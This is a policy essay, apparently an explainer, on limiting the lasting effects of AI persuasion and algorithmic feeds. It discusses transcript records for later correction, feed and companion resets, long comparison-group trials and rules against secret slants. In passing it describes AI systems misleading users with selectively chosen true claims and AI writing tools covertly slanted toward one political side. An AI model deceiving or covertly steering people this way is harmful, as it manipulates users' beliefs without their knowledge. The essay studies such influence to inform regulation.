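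The comparison also uses people's views straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the restriction makes persuasion less lasting. The restriction might even make it more lasting, because people who have a minute and a half to think between messages may consider the arguments more carefully, and psychologists expect attitudes formed that way to last longer.

A narrower limit could apply only when an organisation uses AI to argue its side to people who didn't ask. Chatbots could still answer users' own questions at any length. But regulators would have to distinguish arguing from answering, which would be hard because people often ask questions that invite an argument.

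### Records that a later correction could use

Requiring truthfulness or slowness doesn't help someone whose mind has already changed. The corrective chats about conspiracy theories may have worked because the AI had the full transcript of the first conversation, whereas the failed debrief about biased autocomplete was only a general notice.

If transcripts help correct false beliefs that people got from an AI, companies should keep records of what their systems told people, or give those records to users. Nobody has tested whether transcripts help. Researchers could give some misled people a correction based on their own transcript, and give others an equally long chat with an AI that knows only which theory they discussed. If both worked equally well, there would be little reason to keep the records.

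The main drawback of keeping records in case of a future correction is the risk to privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and these records could leak or end up in court. The UK AI Security Institute, where some members of Hackenburg's team work, does not allow the team to share most of its transcripts, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because someone could train a more persuasive AI on transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed. A company that kept such records would have the same material about millions of customers.

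A company might only need to store a list of the factual claims made in a conversation, without anything the user wrote. Costello and colleagues used AI to extract every factual claim from their conversations, about 40 in each. The list would still reveal what the conversation was about, so the safest place for it is probably the user's own device. If the first AI misled the user with a selection of true claims, the correcting AI could detect this only by working out what had been omitted.

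Keeping records can also conflict with treatment. Doctors treating the 19-year-old who was attached to a chatbot called Noah planned with him to delete his chat history. Any rule on records should therefore let users delete them, even though some will delete evidence needed for a correction.

Letting the company alone decide who needs correcting would harm free expression. An AI that contacted people to rebut opinions they had formed months earlier would be alarming. Correcting only users who ask avoids most of this problem, but people who don't know they were misled won't ask.

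### Resets that clear more than the algorithm

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. The experiment on X suggests that switching to such a feed may not reverse the algorithm's effects on long-term users, perhaps because they still follow accounts they found through the algorithm.

A fuller reset would list the accounts a user had started following since turning the algorithm on, show which ones the algorithm had recommended, and let her remove them all at once. No one has tested whether this would restore users' earlier views. A test on volunteers would be cheap, but the reset might not work, since new follows may not explain the whole shift.

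The reset would disconnect users from some accounts they have come to value, and the people who run those accounts would lose part of their audience. Those losses matter much more if the platform applies the reset automatically than if users choose it. The platform could keep the old list for a few months so that users could restore it.

The equivalent for a chatbot is to erase its memory of the user and restore its default personality. That might weaken an unwanted attachment, but it might also cause the kind of grief that followed updates to Replika. Companies that change a companion without users asking should at least let them return to the earlier version, although this seems to help only partly. It is also unclear whether a reset is easier to bear when users choose it.

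### Comparison groups and longer trials

To measure the remaining share, a company would have to choose a group of people before releasing the feature and withhold it from them. Companies routinely do this to see whether new features raise engagement. They could use the same groups to test whether the features change what people believe or want, and whether those changes last.

The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

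n = 15.7 ÷ d²

A platform with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a study large enough to detect small, lasting changes in people's politics, but few universities could afford to. Turning on X's algorithm shifted people's politics by 0.12 standard deviations, an effect that takes about 1,100 people per group to detect. If three-quarters of that effect faded, detecting the remaining 0.03 would take about 17,400 per group. If 31% of participants also dropped out, as in the ten-month follow-up of AI persuasion, the study would need to start with about 25,000 per group.

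Members of the comparison group would go without the feature for months, which would be a loss to them if it is a good one. Some would use a competitor's version, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The company would also have to ask people about their politics or their relationships, so it would need their consent and would have to give them a good reason to trust it with the answers. An independent body could collect the answers and give the company only the averages.

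Deciding how long to wait before release is harder. More than a third of AI's effect on British political attitudes remained after a month in one study, and 14% after about ten months in another. A one-month trial would show that most of the effect had faded, but not whether the rest ever would. A ten-month trial would often last longer than the product. OpenAI had already withdrawn ChatGPT-4o, one of the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, by the time they surveyed people again in September 2026.

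Companies or governments could test types of features, such as long-term memory or a romantic persona, instead of testing every new model. Companies could also release a feature in stages, which keeps much of the benefit of waiting to learn more before committing. Neither approach fully replaces testing the final product, because a new model may be more persuasive than the one in the trial.

Delay also holds back useful persuasion, such as correcting false beliefs about vaccines. Long trials are easiest to justify for features that could change what people want, such as AI companions. Companies have not yet shown that these trials would catch lasting changes that shorter tests miss.

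### Stricter rules where corrections fail

Regulators could also reserve their strictest rules for kinds of influence that people have tried and failed to undo. Biased autocomplete is the obvious candidate, because neither a warning nor a debrief reduced its effect on people's attitudes.

That evidence is too limited to support such a rule. Researchers have tried only general notices about bias, not a conversation that presents the other side, and the debrief experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts. A rule based only on failed corrections would also have covered the Pelosi deepfake, even though most of the damage to her reputation faded within a week.

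A rule against all lasting influence would have banned even an AI that talked people out of conspiracy theories in 2024. The strictest limits should therefore apply only to lasting influence that uses improper methods, such as deception or a hidden slant.

A rule could forbid companies from secretly instructing an AI writing tool to favour one side of a political question. The failed debriefs strengthen the case for such a rule, because they suggest that telling people about a slant afterwards may not be enough. The rule would prevent little useful persuasion, since an advocacy group could still offer a writing tool that openly supports its cause. However, it would not cover any slant that a model picked up in training without anyone instructing it. A ban on every slant would be much more dangerous to free expression, because officials would have to decide what counts as a neutral essay on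 rent control.

Rules that impose stricter limits when a correction fails to reverse a change in people's views would also give companies a reason not to test corrections, or to test them in the most flattering way. A company could measure people minutes after the correction, compare them with their own earlier views, or report only an average that hides the few who didn't recover. To prevent this, regulators could apply the stricter limits by default to features designed to change people's views, and relax them once an independent team has measured how much of the change remains months later, compared with people who were never exposed. This would put the burden of proof on the company, and it would be hardest on small developers and charities, which can't easily pay for a trial with tens of thousands of people.
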